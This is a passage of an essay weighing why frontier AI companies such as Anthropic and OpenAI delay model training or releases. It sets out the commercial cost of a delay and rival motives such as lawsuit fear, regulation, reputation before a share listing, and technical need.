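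Delaying a finished product usually hurts a company more. Dean W. Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison's *Quoting Dean W. Ball*, argues that a frontier model earns back much of its cost in the few months before rivals match it. If that period lasts 20 weeks and rivals keep to their own dates, launching six weeks late loses 30% of it. The company has also already paid for the training, and customers may be waiting.

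A company can recover more easily from a delay before training, because it can use its computers for customers or other research in the meantime and may catch up later. Suppose it planned to start pretraining in mid-November, spend three months on it and four more on further training and tests, and release the model in mid-June. A six-week delay would move the release to the end of July. But if its safeguards against misuse wouldn't have been ready until mid-July, the delay would postpone the launch by only about two weeks. If nothing else holds up the launch and the company can't catch up, it loses the full six weeks of sales.

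Delaying a model's training can also slow a company's research more than delaying its release, because staff can use a finished model before customers get it. This difference matters more as companies use AI to build AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate more of this work, according to thezvi.

The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. If a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the previous one, two weeks without it sets them back a little over two days (14 − 14/1.2). At the same speedup, a 90-day wait would set them back only about 15 days. The setback would be much larger if a new model made research several times faster, which is also when the danger the rule is meant to address would be greatest.

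### Why a company might hold back

Fear of lawsuits and regulation could explain a lot of this caution. CBS News reports that Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm from its models and that it was not sure it had enough insurance. Boston 25 News reports that the company also warned that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring a public backlash and sweeping new rules. After the government's intervention in June, every company also knew that officials might stop a model they considered dangerous.

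This explanation fits the pauses after the summer's incidents very well. It fits the Mythos decision less well, because Anthropic made it before the intervention, although a company might fear a lawsuit at any time. One test would be to look at risks for which nobody could sue or fine the company. Anthropic's limit on its internal use of one model seems a promising case, since no customer would have seen the danger. But the summer's incidents showed that a model can harm outsiders before its release, so even internal caution may protect a company from lawsuits.

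One commenter suspected that Anthropic had timed its delay to end as the new Congress arrives in January. Before the November elections, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so it can't have chosen to delay because of the result. It could still have timed its publicity about the delay with Congress in mind.

The timing of Anthropic's disclosures doesn't fit well with another possible motive for the delay, improving its reputation before the share listing. A company trying to impress investors with its caution would probably have advertised the delay before selling its shares. Anthropic listed it among the risks in its prospectus and didn't publicize it until 11 days after trading began. thezvi thinks the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic reassured investors first and collected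 the public praise later, but this could only explain when it publicized the delay, not why it accepted one.

Tech Trenches argues more broadly that Anthropic's warnings this year have repeatedly come close to product launches and financing. This timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company has lately released a model roughly every month, so any announcement will fall within about two weeks of a launch.

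The share price also provides very little evidence of what investors thought the six-week delay would cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to ABC News, but investors could have read about the delay a month earlier, and funds that follow an MSCI index had to buy the shares that day.

Technical need is the hardest explanation to separate from ethics, because unsafe models are often bad products too. Technical need probably explains much of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and a training run on insecure computers is a poor investment even for a company that cares only about money. OpenAI's internal records could show whether engineers thought the model was ready to sell and whether customers testing it had complained. If both groups were satisfied and executives stopped the launch to protect outsiders, the ethical explanation would be much stronger.

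An ethical motive should matter most when a model is ready, customers want it, the danger falls on strangers and a rival is close. Mythos comes closest to meeting these conditions, so it is the best evidence that concern for others has led a company to delay a profitable product. Ethics may not have been the only motive, since few people make large decisions for one reason. A company's leaders may hold back a model partly because they care about others and partly because they fear a scandal, and the fear of scandal may give them the support they need to act on their concern.

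Anthropic's January deadline offers a better chance to separate these motives. The listing is over, so the company no longer has to sell those shares, and the computers set aside for the training run will be idle. If the new security systems are ready by then, fear of theft will no longer justify waiting. Tests of the model's alignment might still look poor, and OpenAI or Google might have just released something better. If Anthropic extended the delay under those conditions, and an evaluator confirmed that the run could have started, the decision would be hard to explain without some concern for other people.
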